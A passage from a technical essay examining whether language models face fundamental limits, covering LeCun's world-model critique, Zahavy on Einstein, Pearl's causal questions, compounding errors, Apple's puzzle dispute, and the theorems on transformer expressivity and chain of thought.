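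LeCun's own account of science makes the byte count seem even less useful. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he gives the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity without using the position and speed of every molecule. He thinks that finding such summaries and discarding what can't be predicted is the root of intelligence. If he is right, most of the 10¹⁴ bytes should be discarded, and text may contain much of what is worth keeping, because people have already discarded much of the rest.

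Measured in words, a child learns from far less data than a language model. Frank (2023) estimates that a child who hears little language has heard about 6 million words by the age of five. The text in the 2024 version of LeCun's argument comes to about 7.5 trillion words, over a million times as many. Yet the child can learn the rules of a new board game, while models trained on human amounts of language produce, at best, incoherent autocompletion. LeCun would explain the difference by what the child has seen. Another possibility is that evolution has equipped the human brain to learn more from each word.

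Blind people can understand physics without the visual data in LeCun's calculation. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox as a baby, held Isaac Newton's former chair at Cambridge in the early eighteenth century and lectured on optics. Cases like his don't show that text is enough, because a blind child still handles objects, hears them fall and moves among them.

### What LeCun claims in 2026

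LeCun left Meta after announcing his departure in November 2025. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he then raised about $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds an alternative to language models. This gives him a commercial interest in the argument, though he was already making it years earlier.

He told Gamble that language models are useful but will "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. He argued that a system has to predict the consequences of its actions to act intelligently, and that language models are "completely incapable" of this. In the conversation with Manyika, he said they lack a world model, which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A system with one could plan for a situation it had never encountered by trying out actions in the model first. He also complained that developers have to train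 language models on the questions people are likely to ask, and that a model can suddenly produce nonsense when someone asks an unusual version of one.

LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and computer code. In those fields, he told Gamble, manipulating symbols is "actually kind of the substrate of reasoning", so a system that has only symbols isn't missing anything. His prediction now concerns everyday common sense, planning and the physical world, so a language model no longer refutes it by proving a hard theorem, nor can he cite failures in mathematics as support.

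However, the exception is hard to limit. Changing a line of code is an action, and the programmer has to predict what the program will do as a result. If language models are good at this, they can predict the consequences of at least some actions. Much of physics is also symbol manipulation once someone has written the equations. LeCun's claim is more plausible where nobody has turned the problem into symbols, as when a robot has to fold a wet towel.

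### Einstein's lift

Tom Zahavy argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can't invent the basic assumptions of a new scientific theory, though he accepts that they can find patterns and are rapidly learning to prove things. Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, where he contributed to AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems.

Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Someone who knows that rain wets the street and sees rain can deduce that the street will be wet. Someone who has often seen wet streets after rain can arrive at the rule by induction. Someone who knows the rule and finds the street wet can guess that it rained, which is abduction. The guess may be wrong, since a water main may have burst. Zahavy is interested in a more ambitious kind of abduction, where the explanation is a rule nobody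 has thought of before. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he accepts that language models can do the ordinary kind, such as matching symptoms to a known disease as a doctor does.

Zahavy's case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it, which is why everything falls at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained with an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so its training would not have led it to rebuild the theory of space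 and time. It might have explained Mercury's drift by adding Vulcan, as the astronomers did.

Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed lift that is speeding up through empty space. If the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. The physicist can't tell this apart from gravity, and Einstein concluded that the two were the same. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this conclusion by simulating a bodily experience, and that a language model can't do this because it has only words. He allows that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might even have avoided an error about static gravitational fields that delayed Einstein by two years.

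Zahavy's point about missing errors applies to a system trained on measurements of planets and falling bodies. A language model is trained on text, where its prediction errors are far from zero, and a paper announcing a surprising theory would be especially hard to predict. Einstein also had a signal other than prediction error, because Newton's gravity, which acts instantly across any distance, conflicted with the newer theories of electromagnetic fields. Zahavy mentions this himself and thinks an AI could find the contradiction, much as it finds a bug in a program. His remaining argument is that finding a contradiction is not enough to resolve it.

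Other critics doubt that the solution has to come from the body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. No bodily sensation suggests this. They say Planck was responding to a mathematical failure in classical physics, which implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy. Histories of physics usually give a different motive. New infrared measurements had contradicted the radiation law he favoured, and he found a formula that fitted them before he had a theory to explain it. Planck is a good counterexample to the claim about bodies on either account, but if the the usual history is right, he is not a counterexample to the claim about errors, because the measurements had shown him that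 his law was wrong.

Balani and Panda also describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who notes that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. His route shows that the theory can be reached without imagining the lift. Feynman did have the advantage of knowing which equations he was looking for, and quantum field theory didn't exist in 1915.

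Balani and Panda don't conclude that language models can make the jump. They think a system abandons a basic assumption only when keeping it has serious consequences for the system, and that being wrong has no consequences for a finished model, because its parameters no longer change. This is true while the model answers a question, but during training every error changes the parameters.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests the first two in an experiment with 259 problems and 14 models. In each problem the usual answer breaks a stated condition, so the model has to reject it and find another. Several models did so correctly, which counts against the idea that a language model can only repeat the most familiar continuation. But the researchers supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to work out which conditions a theory of gravity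 should meet.

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) holds that language models have absorbed the patterns of human explanation from human writing and lack people's ways of checking them. Someone might still raise this objection against a model that proposed a good new theory. The objection may fairly describe where the model's ability comes from, but it wouldn't make a correct theory wrong.

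### Watching and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a more general reason to doubt that a system can learn how the world works just by observing it. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and Dana Mackenzie distinguish three kinds of question: what tends to go with what, what would happen if someone did something, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Pearl argues that data about the first kind can't by themselves answer the other two.

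Suppose someone watches a barometer for 100 days. The needle falls on 30 of them, and a storm follows on 24 of those. On the other 70 days there are 7 storms. The chance of a storm after the needle falls is therefore 80 percent. Now suppose someone pushes the needle down by hand every day. If the needle caused storms, there would be a storm on 80 percent of days. If low air pressure causes both the storms and the needle's fall, pushing the needle changes nothing, and storms come on 31 days in 100 as before. In Pearl's notation,

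P(storm | needle low) = 0.80, but P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.80 or 0.31

where "do" marks an action instead of an observation. Both explanations fit the 100 days perfectly, and so would a record of 100,000 days.

The best reply is that text records interventions as well as observations, so a text predictor has access to the results of many experiments it didn't perform. A sentence such as "I pushed the needle down and the weather stayed fine" reports an intervention and its result. Medical journals describe trials that gave some patients a drug and others a placebo, and repair manuals explain what happens if you loosen the wrong screw. Writers also state what causes what, and Pearl's own methods show how to answer many causal questions from observations, given correct causal assumptions.

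People can also learn a lot from observation alone if they find the right way to describe what they see. Astronomers can't move planets, as LeCun told Manyika, yet their predictions became much simpler once they put the Sun at the centre. Guerzhoy points out that Kepler relied largely on measurements Tycho Brahe had already made, though he concedes that the octopus might learn more slowly because it can't choose its observations.

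Pearl's argument still applies to questions that nobody has tested. If no one has given a drug to people with a certain disease, and existing knowledge doesn't settle what it would do, reading more won't settle it either. A human scientist in a library has the same problem, but can leave and run the experiment. LeCun says babies of about eight months do something similar when they throw one toy after another off a high chair to see whether everything falls.

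### Models that also see

Most of these arguments are about systems trained only on text. Many current models are trained on other data too, as Xiaomi's was on images, video and sound. Bender and Koller allowed in 2020 that a system might learn meaning if its data linked words to things outside language, as captioned photographs do, so their argument gives no reason to think such models must fail. Neither does Browning and LeCun's conclusion, which is about systems trained on language alone.

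LeCun has a separate objection to models that treat video like text. Developers cut the images into small squares, turn each square into something like a word, and train the model to predict what comes next. He told Manyika that this "doesn't work that well". A language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to give one to every possible video frame. Even a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 dots has about 10⁷⁷ possible versions. He asked Gamble to imagine a pen balanced upright on a hand. The pen will fall when the hand lets go, but nobody can predict which way, so a model that has to predict every pixel wastes capacity on the direction.

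The number of possible frames doesn't prove that the method must fail. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible passages of 100 tokens, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. A video model can likewise predict a frame one square at a time. The direction in which the pen falls is like the toss of a coin. It adds an unavoidable amount to the loss, but the model can still learn that pens fall. LeCun may well be right that predicting every detail is inefficient, but that wouldn't make the method impossible in principle.

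His alternative, called JEPA, learns a simplified description of each scene and predicts only that. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the results of one such system, V-JEPA 2. After learning from video, it needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to control robot arms that picked up and moved objects in two laboratories, though the researchers had collected no robot data in either. This is good evidence that watching video teaches something useful for action, but it doesn't show that predicting pixels or tokens couldn't teach the same thing.

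Zahavy's and Pearl's arguments are harder to answer by adding video, because a film of a barometer has the same gap as a written record of one. Zahavy says that Veo, Google's video generator, shows apples falling only because unsupported things usually fall in its training data. He has more hope for Genie, another Google system, because it generates scenes that a user can act in. To repeat Einstein's experiment, he argues, a system would need to be able to cut the lift's cable and see what happened. But a simulated world can only show what follows from its own rules, so if Genie had learned the wrong physics, its simulations would confirm the wrong theory.

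Reinforcement learning and tools let a model actually intervene, at least in software. It can edit a program, rerun the tests and observe the result, and its training can reward it for predicting that result well. Pearl's objection doesn't apply to what it learns this way. To test a new drug or material, the model would need a person or a robot to carry out the experiment.

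## The case that token-by-token generation fails on long problems

Another of LeCun's arguments against language models is about how they generate text. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a mistake early in a long answer can spoil everything after it. He presented the argument at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

### The compounding-error formula

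Suppose a model gets each token wrong with probability e, and a single wrong token ruins the text. The probability that a text of n tokens is right is then

P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, a text of 100 tokens is right 37 percent of the time. A text of 1,000 tokens is right 0.004 percent of the time, or about once in 23,000 attempts.

The formula holds only if errors are independent, the error rate stays constant, and the model never recovers from a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) adopts these assumptions for its own calculations and then tests them. The formula also treats every departure from the expected text as fatal. One wrong digit ruins a long multiplication, but a letter is no worse for using "big" instead of "large". The relevant e is the rate of fatal errors, which may be much lower than the rate of unexpected words.

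Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, prove a version of the argument that allows for recovery. Let c be the highest probability that a calculation that has gone wrong returns to the right value at the next step, and sₙ the probability that it is right after n steps. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − e − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c

As n grows, this upper bound approaches c/(c + e). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny, because in their setting a wrong calculation becomes right again only by luck. With e at 0.01 and c at 0.0001, the bound falls to about 1 percent. But if a model checks its work and this raises c to 0.09, the bound falls only to 90 percent, however long the calculation. The conclusion depends heavily on whether models can find and correct their own mistakes.

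Repeating each step also helps. Suppose a program asks for every step three times and keeps the majority answer. Even if wrong answers always agree, a step fails only when at least two of the three tries are wrong. The probability of that is 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or 0.000298 when e is 0.01. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises from 0.004 percent to about 74 percent. For 10,000 steps it is only 5 percent, but five tries per step raise that to 91 percent. These figures hold only if the tries are independent.

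Sinha and colleagues also rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

When the error rate per step, e, is 0.01, the model has an even chance of completing H = 69 steps without an error. When e is 0.001, H is 693. The score on a test of short questions would rise only from 99 to 99.9 percent, but the model could now complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. The formula sets a limit for a given error rate, so it limits the method only if something prevents the error rate from falling.

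### Random slips or a missing method

The multiplication failures described earlier come from *Faith and Fate*, which tested two other tasks. One was a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in which house. The other was to pick the numbers from a list with the largest possible sum, without picking any two that are next to each other. On all three tasks, the models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. Even when Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on examples that showed every intermediate step, it failed on problems larger than those examples.

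They also checked the intermediate steps in the models' answers. Some steps were wrong even though their inputs were right, and others were calculated correctly from inputs that were already wrong. The second kind was usually more common, as expected if errors compound.

Other results in the paper suggest that the models had no general method. The partial calculations behind correctly solved problems had appeared in the training data much more often than those behind failed ones. When the trained model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size not included in its training, 82.3 percent of its correct answers had a mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of the products from its original training text. A model like that fails on larger problems because it hasn't learned how to solve them, rather than because it makes occasional mistakes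 with a method it has learned.

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removes this difficulty. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number such as 37 or −52. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

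The error rate rose as the task went on rather than staying constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had written, some right and some wrong. With an error-free history, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The models made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, so their errors weren't independent either. Increasing model size didn't eliminate this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it arises because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and more mistakes are a likely continuation of a history full of them. This dependence makes the problem worse than LeCun's formula implies.

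Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought didn't have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards success rather than a likely continuation, and because the models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

Chain of thought also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. Among 2025 models that used it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If LeCun's formula applied here, GPT-5's error rate would be about 1 in 10,000 per number. But addition is a very simple task, and a long sum is easier than many long problems because a model can add the numbers in any order.

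### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

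The researchers tested models including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Claude was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the models began to fail at seven or eight. Near that point they wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution algorithm made no real difference.

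Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the failures came mainly from the design of the tests. One objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with a boat that holds k people is solvable only when k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. For six or more pairs, the Apple team had used a boat that holds three people, which can take at most five pairs across. They later removed those puzzles. But the objection doesn't explain why the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

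Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit, or stopped early because they expected to reach it. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes around 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The Apple team dropped all puzzles with more than 12 disks. However, most models failed before reaching nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short, but that can't be the whole explanation. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255, and saving space doesn't easily explain a wrong move that early.

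The results don't fit the simple compounding formula well either. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If the error rate per move were constant, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same point in both. In River Crossing, Claude made only about four valid moves. Random token choice wasn't the main cause of the failures, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when it always chose the most likely token. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which applies a compounding-error model to the same four puzzles, treats length as one of three causes of difficulty, along with the number of moves available at each step and how local the effects of a move are.

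Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and that allowing tools would be like letting a student use software in an exam on integrating by hand. That is a fair reason to exclude tools when testing what a model can work out in text, but not when testing what a system built on the model can accomplish.

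### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, writing out all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The language models it used were fairly small and hadn't been trained to reason at length.

Much of the result came from the harness, which split the task into single moves and gave each model call only the information needed for one move, so that earlier mistakes and irrelevant text couldn't build up in the input. It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It also discarded responses with warning signs such as bad formatting, because a badly formatted response is more likely to contain a wrong move.

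If a model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, the right one wins the vote with probability

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34 percent chance of completing all the moves correctly. A lead of four gives about a 99 percent chance, because the extra vote cuts the error rate at each step by a factor of about 100.

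Models have to vote at each step. When Sinha and colleagues had models vote on the result of many additions at once, voting let them handle only slightly longer sums. Most attempts at a long calculation may contain a mistake by the end, which would leave the right answer without a majority. Voting at each step removes a mistake before later steps depend on it. But as with the chess players' moves, a vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share, and more votes only make that mistake more likely to win.

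MAKER refutes the claim that compounding errors must make any system built on a language model fail once a task is long enough. It doesn't show that a model could have solved the Tower of Hanoi in one continuous answer, or that it could have divided the task into steps itself. Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance, and they describe finding good ways to split a task automatically as an open problem. The Tower of Hanoi divides into moves, but someone trying to prove a new theorem may not know the steps until the proof is nearly finished.

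### A shortcut learned in training

Voting and checking work only if the model is usually right at each step. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that LeCun's formula assumes this and describes how a good predictor can go wrong while it writes. They argue instead that next-token training may not produce a good predictor, because during training the model always sees the correct beginning of the answer.

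They demonstrate this with a simple route-finding task. Several paths lead out from a central point, like the arms of a star, and never meet again. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the starting point and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 60, and the two paths are

7 → 12 → 45 → 31

7 → 88 → 3 → 60

The right answer is 7, 88, 3, 60. The only hard part is choosing 88 instead of 12, and the easiest way to do that is to work backwards from the goal, since 60 follows 3, 3 follows 88, and 88 follows 7.

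During training, however, the model's input already contains "7, 88" when it has to predict the next number. It can find the link that begins with 88 and copy the 3 without using the goal. It can get the 60 the same way. Once it has learned this shortcut, it predicts everything after the first choice perfectly, so those later numbers provide no further training signal. Only the first choice could still train it to work backwards, but partial progress doesn't improve that prediction. A model that traces two links back correctly and gets the third wrong does no better than one that guesses. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under their assumptions, the time needed to find the whole method this way grows exponentially with the length of the path.

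Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the larger GPT-2, and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 examples each. All three learned the training examples perfectly. On new stars of the same shape, they chose the right path about as often as a random guess would, which is 50 percent of the time with two paths and 20 percent with five. When given a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal, as a network using the shortcut would.

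Writing the answer backwards solved the problem. If the model has to begin with 60, each number has only one possible predecessor, so every step is easy to learn. Even networks with no earlier training then solved the task. Another approach was to hide the correct beginning of the answer during training and make the model predict the whole path from the list of links. This removes the shortcut, but it worked only on some of the easier stars, and on most of the others the networks couldn't learn the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also reports that it didn't work consistently.

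Training fails to find the right method even though the objective favours it. With five paths, a random first choice has a loss of 2.3 bits, while a model that works backwards has zero loss. The failure seems avoidable where the training text includes the working, because a model that had learned to write the path backwards in its chain of thought could then copy it out forwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that ordinary text causes similar failures, for example in stories whose opening conflict depends on a backstory revealed later, but they say this would be hard to test.

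### A theorem about the lowest loss

In December 2025, Cao and Vempala proved in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that a model can learn to get long passages right from the next-token objective. Their proof considers a checker, a small program that reads some real text and the k tokens that follow it, then outputs yes or no. For example, it might output yes whenever those tokens contain an arithmetic mistake. If a checker outputs yes more often for a model's continuations than for real ones, it can tell them apart.

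The proof uses any such checker to improve the model. Suppose the rate at which the checker outputs yes differs by α between the model's text and real text. A slightly larger network could include the checker and use it to make the suspicious continuations less likely, which would lower the loss by at least α²/4k per token. So if training has found the lowest loss at the present size, and a slightly larger network can't lower it by that much, no such checker exists. The loss can't keep falling by that amount forever, so for most model sizes there is no such checker. Nobody has to find or build the checkers. The required size grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the length of the whole document.

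For example, suppose the training text contains only correct arithmetic, k is 1,000, and the largest allowed difference is 0.01. Averaged over starting points in the text, the checker would find a mistake in at most 1 percent of the model's 1,000-token continuations. Under LeCun's formula with e at 0.01, nearly all of them would contain a mistake. So the theorem shows that it is not true of every model trained to predict the next token that small errors must build up this way.

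The theorem depends on strong assumptions, though. It covers recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, but not transformers. It also requires training to reach the lowest possible loss for the network's size, which ordinary training may not do. Reaching that loss can depend on very small gains. If k is 100 and α is 0.1, including the checker might lower the loss by only 0.000025 nats per token. The results on star-shaped graphs are consistent with the theorem because the networks that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained never reached the lowest loss. A simple checker can test whether a path reaches the goal, so a large enough network with that loss would usually choose the right path.

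The guarantee limits the network's size but not its running time, which may grow exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts. Like Yudkowsky, they give the example of a number followed by its prime factors, which are much quicker to check than to find.

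## What mathematical proofs say about the limits

Cao and Vempala's theorem is about what a network achieves if training succeeds. Most proofs about transformers ignore training and are about what a network could compute with perfectly chosen parameters. That depends mainly on whether the network has to answer immediately or can write out intermediate steps first.

### How much a transformer can do in one pass

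Each layer of a transformer updates a list of numbers for every token in the text. An operation called attention lets all positions collect information from other positions at the same time. A longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel, but the number of layers is fixed. A model with 80 layers has only 80 rounds of processing before it produces the next token, whether the input has ten tokens or a million.

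Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) gave the first proofs that this design restricts what transformers can do. One test case was parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Hahn began with a simplified "hard" attention, in which each attention unit looks only at the position with the highest score. He proved that fixing a small share of the bits can capture the model's attention, so that its output depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the model's output.

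Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions. Hahn showed that flipping one bit in a string of n bits then changes the model's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In long strings, the model therefore gives almost the same probabilities whether the number of 1s is even or odd, and its loss approaches that of guessing. But even a tiny difference can make the correct answer the more probable one. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that gets parity right every time. They also used layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the model's internal numbers, to bring its loss as close to zero as they liked.

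Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a broader result in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They compared transformers with threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that each count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. They showed that if the precision of a transformer's numbers, in bits, grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a threshold circuit can reproduce anything the transformer does in one pass. The circuit's depth stays constant as the input grows, and its number of gates grows only polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the length. Computer scientists call the problems such circuits can solve TC⁰. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought place them inside this class.

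TC⁰ includes multiplying and dividing whole numbers, so the theorem doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed at multiplying four-digit numbers. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ excludes tasks such as working out everything that follows from a long list of if-then rules, or checking whether a large set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The claim that transformers can't do these tasks in one pass depends on this being true, which nobody has proved.

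Merrill and Sabharwal add that their result covers only exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, so a real model might still solve short cases of a hard problem, or get long ones right most of the time. They also suggest a more general "parallelism tradeoff", in which any design that lets hardware process all the positions in a text at once would probably have a similar limit. Transformers are practical to train on trillions of tokens because they allow this. If the tradeoff holds, making the network wider wouldn't remove the limit, and adding layers would only postpone it.

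### Rearranging five objects

Suppose five cups stand in the order A B C D E, and a model reads a list of instructions for rearranging them:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the last one to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the third and the fifth | E B D C A |

The list may contain thousands of instructions, and the model has to give the final order. It can't just count how often each instruction occurs, because the sequence matters. If the first two instructions changed places, they would produce A E B C D instead of E B A C D.

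The task is easy for a model that writes down the order after each instruction. Five cups have 120 possible orders and 120 possible rearrangements, so each step is a lookup in a table with 14,400 entries. The table stays the same size however long the list of instructions is.

A model that has to answer at once can't work through the list this way, because it would run out of layers. It could instead combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 instructions and 20 for about a million. Longer lists need more rounds, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few for this method. In the 1980s, the mathematician David Barrington proved that rearranging five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which most researchers believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no method would let a transformer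 solve the task in one pass for lists of every length.

In practice this limit could be very high. If each round took two layers, an 80-layer model could handle a list of about a trillion instructions. But a model may fail on much shorter lists because it hasn't learned the pairing method. In an experiment on composing permutations in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), models without the partial results were right only about 20 percent of the time in most cases, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

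### What writing out the steps adds

The circuit theorem no longer applies once a model takes its own output as input, as Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022. Each token it generates starts another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use the result of the previous pass. Training can still process a whole worked solution in parallel because the text already contains every step, so the model has to work serially only when it generates text.

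*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds. The limits in the first two rows of its results depend on the same kind of unproven assumptions as before.

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
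| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the cup task |
| About n² | Whether a route exists through the one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Computer scientists call the last group P. It contains problems that some program can solve in time that grows like n² or n³, for example, instead of doubling with each additional token.

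The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. At the next step, attention looks up what the machine last wrote at the current place on the tape. If t is the number of tokens the model writes, the result is roughly

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

Here TIME(t) is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, CoT(t) is the set a transformer can solve by writing t tokens, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The first half means that t tokens are enough to imitate t steps of the machine. The second half holds because a computer can simulate the transformer, and the work for each new token grows with the number of tokens before it.

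This replaces a restrictive limit with one that applies to every ordinary computer. If a problem lies outside P, no conventional program can solve it in polynomial time either. People seem to be in a similar position to the transformer, since few could follow a hundred cup swaps at a glance but nearly anyone could with a pencil.

The theorem makes some idealised assumptions. For example, each attention unit averages equally over the positions it selects, and the layer normalisation is slightly more general than the usual kind. Polynomial time can also be too long to be practical. With 1,000 input tokens, a method that needs n³ steps would take a billion tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be intractable in practice.

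Some researchers add steps without adding words, by running the same layers repeatedly on the network's internal numbers before it writes anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports a proof that these looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds. These theorems depend on how many steps can follow one another.

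### Learning from worked steps

Suitable parameters are of little use if training can't find them. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proved a result about learning, using a linear predictor, which is much simpler than a transformer. To score a possible next token, a linear predictor multiplies each earlier token by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the token with the highest score. If the tokens are only 0 and 1, the predictor outputs 1 when the total reaches a threshold.

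A linear predictor can't even tell in one step whether exactly one of two bits is 1. For that it would need a total at or above the threshold for the inputs 1,0 and 0,1, and below it for 0,0 and 1,1. But the totals for the first two inputs add up to the same number as the totals for the other two, so this is impossible. The problem disappears if the predictor first writes a token c that is 1 only when both bits are 1:

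c = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2

answer = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2c ≥ 1

Both lines are linear rules. Malach uses this idea to show that a linear predictor can imitate any efficient computer program by writing enough intermediate tokens. He also proves that for any such program, there is a dataset on which ordinary next-token training would produce a linear predictor that approximates the program.

To test the idea, Malach trained a fairly simple network, with 775 million parameters and no attention mechanism, to multiply four-digit numbers. Its training examples spelled out every step of the working. It got 96.9 percent of 1,000 unseen problems exactly right, while other researchers had measured GPT-4 at 5.3 percent. The comparison favours Malach's network because it was trained only on this task. He also didn't test it on longer numbers, where the GPT-3 model that Dziri and colleagues trained on worked steps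 had failed. But his experiment shows that detailed working can make up for a very simple design.

The theorem assumes that someone supplies the right intermediate steps. Malach acknowledges that such data may be costly or impossible to obtain. The steps are available for long multiplication, which textbooks teach, but not for a proof that nobody has found. He concludes that if some computer program could achieve human-level general intelligence, a simple next-token predictor trained on suitable data could in theory achieve it too. However, the most direct way to produce that data would be to run the program and record its steps, which requires already having the program.

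Malach's construction also lets the predictor use different weights for each token it writes, whereas a real language model uses the same weights every time. Magen, Joshi and Vardi removed this difference in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026). They proved that a single artificial neuron, which takes one weighted sum and applies one fixed function to it, can imitate any circuit of such neurons if it runs repeatedly and reads its own output.

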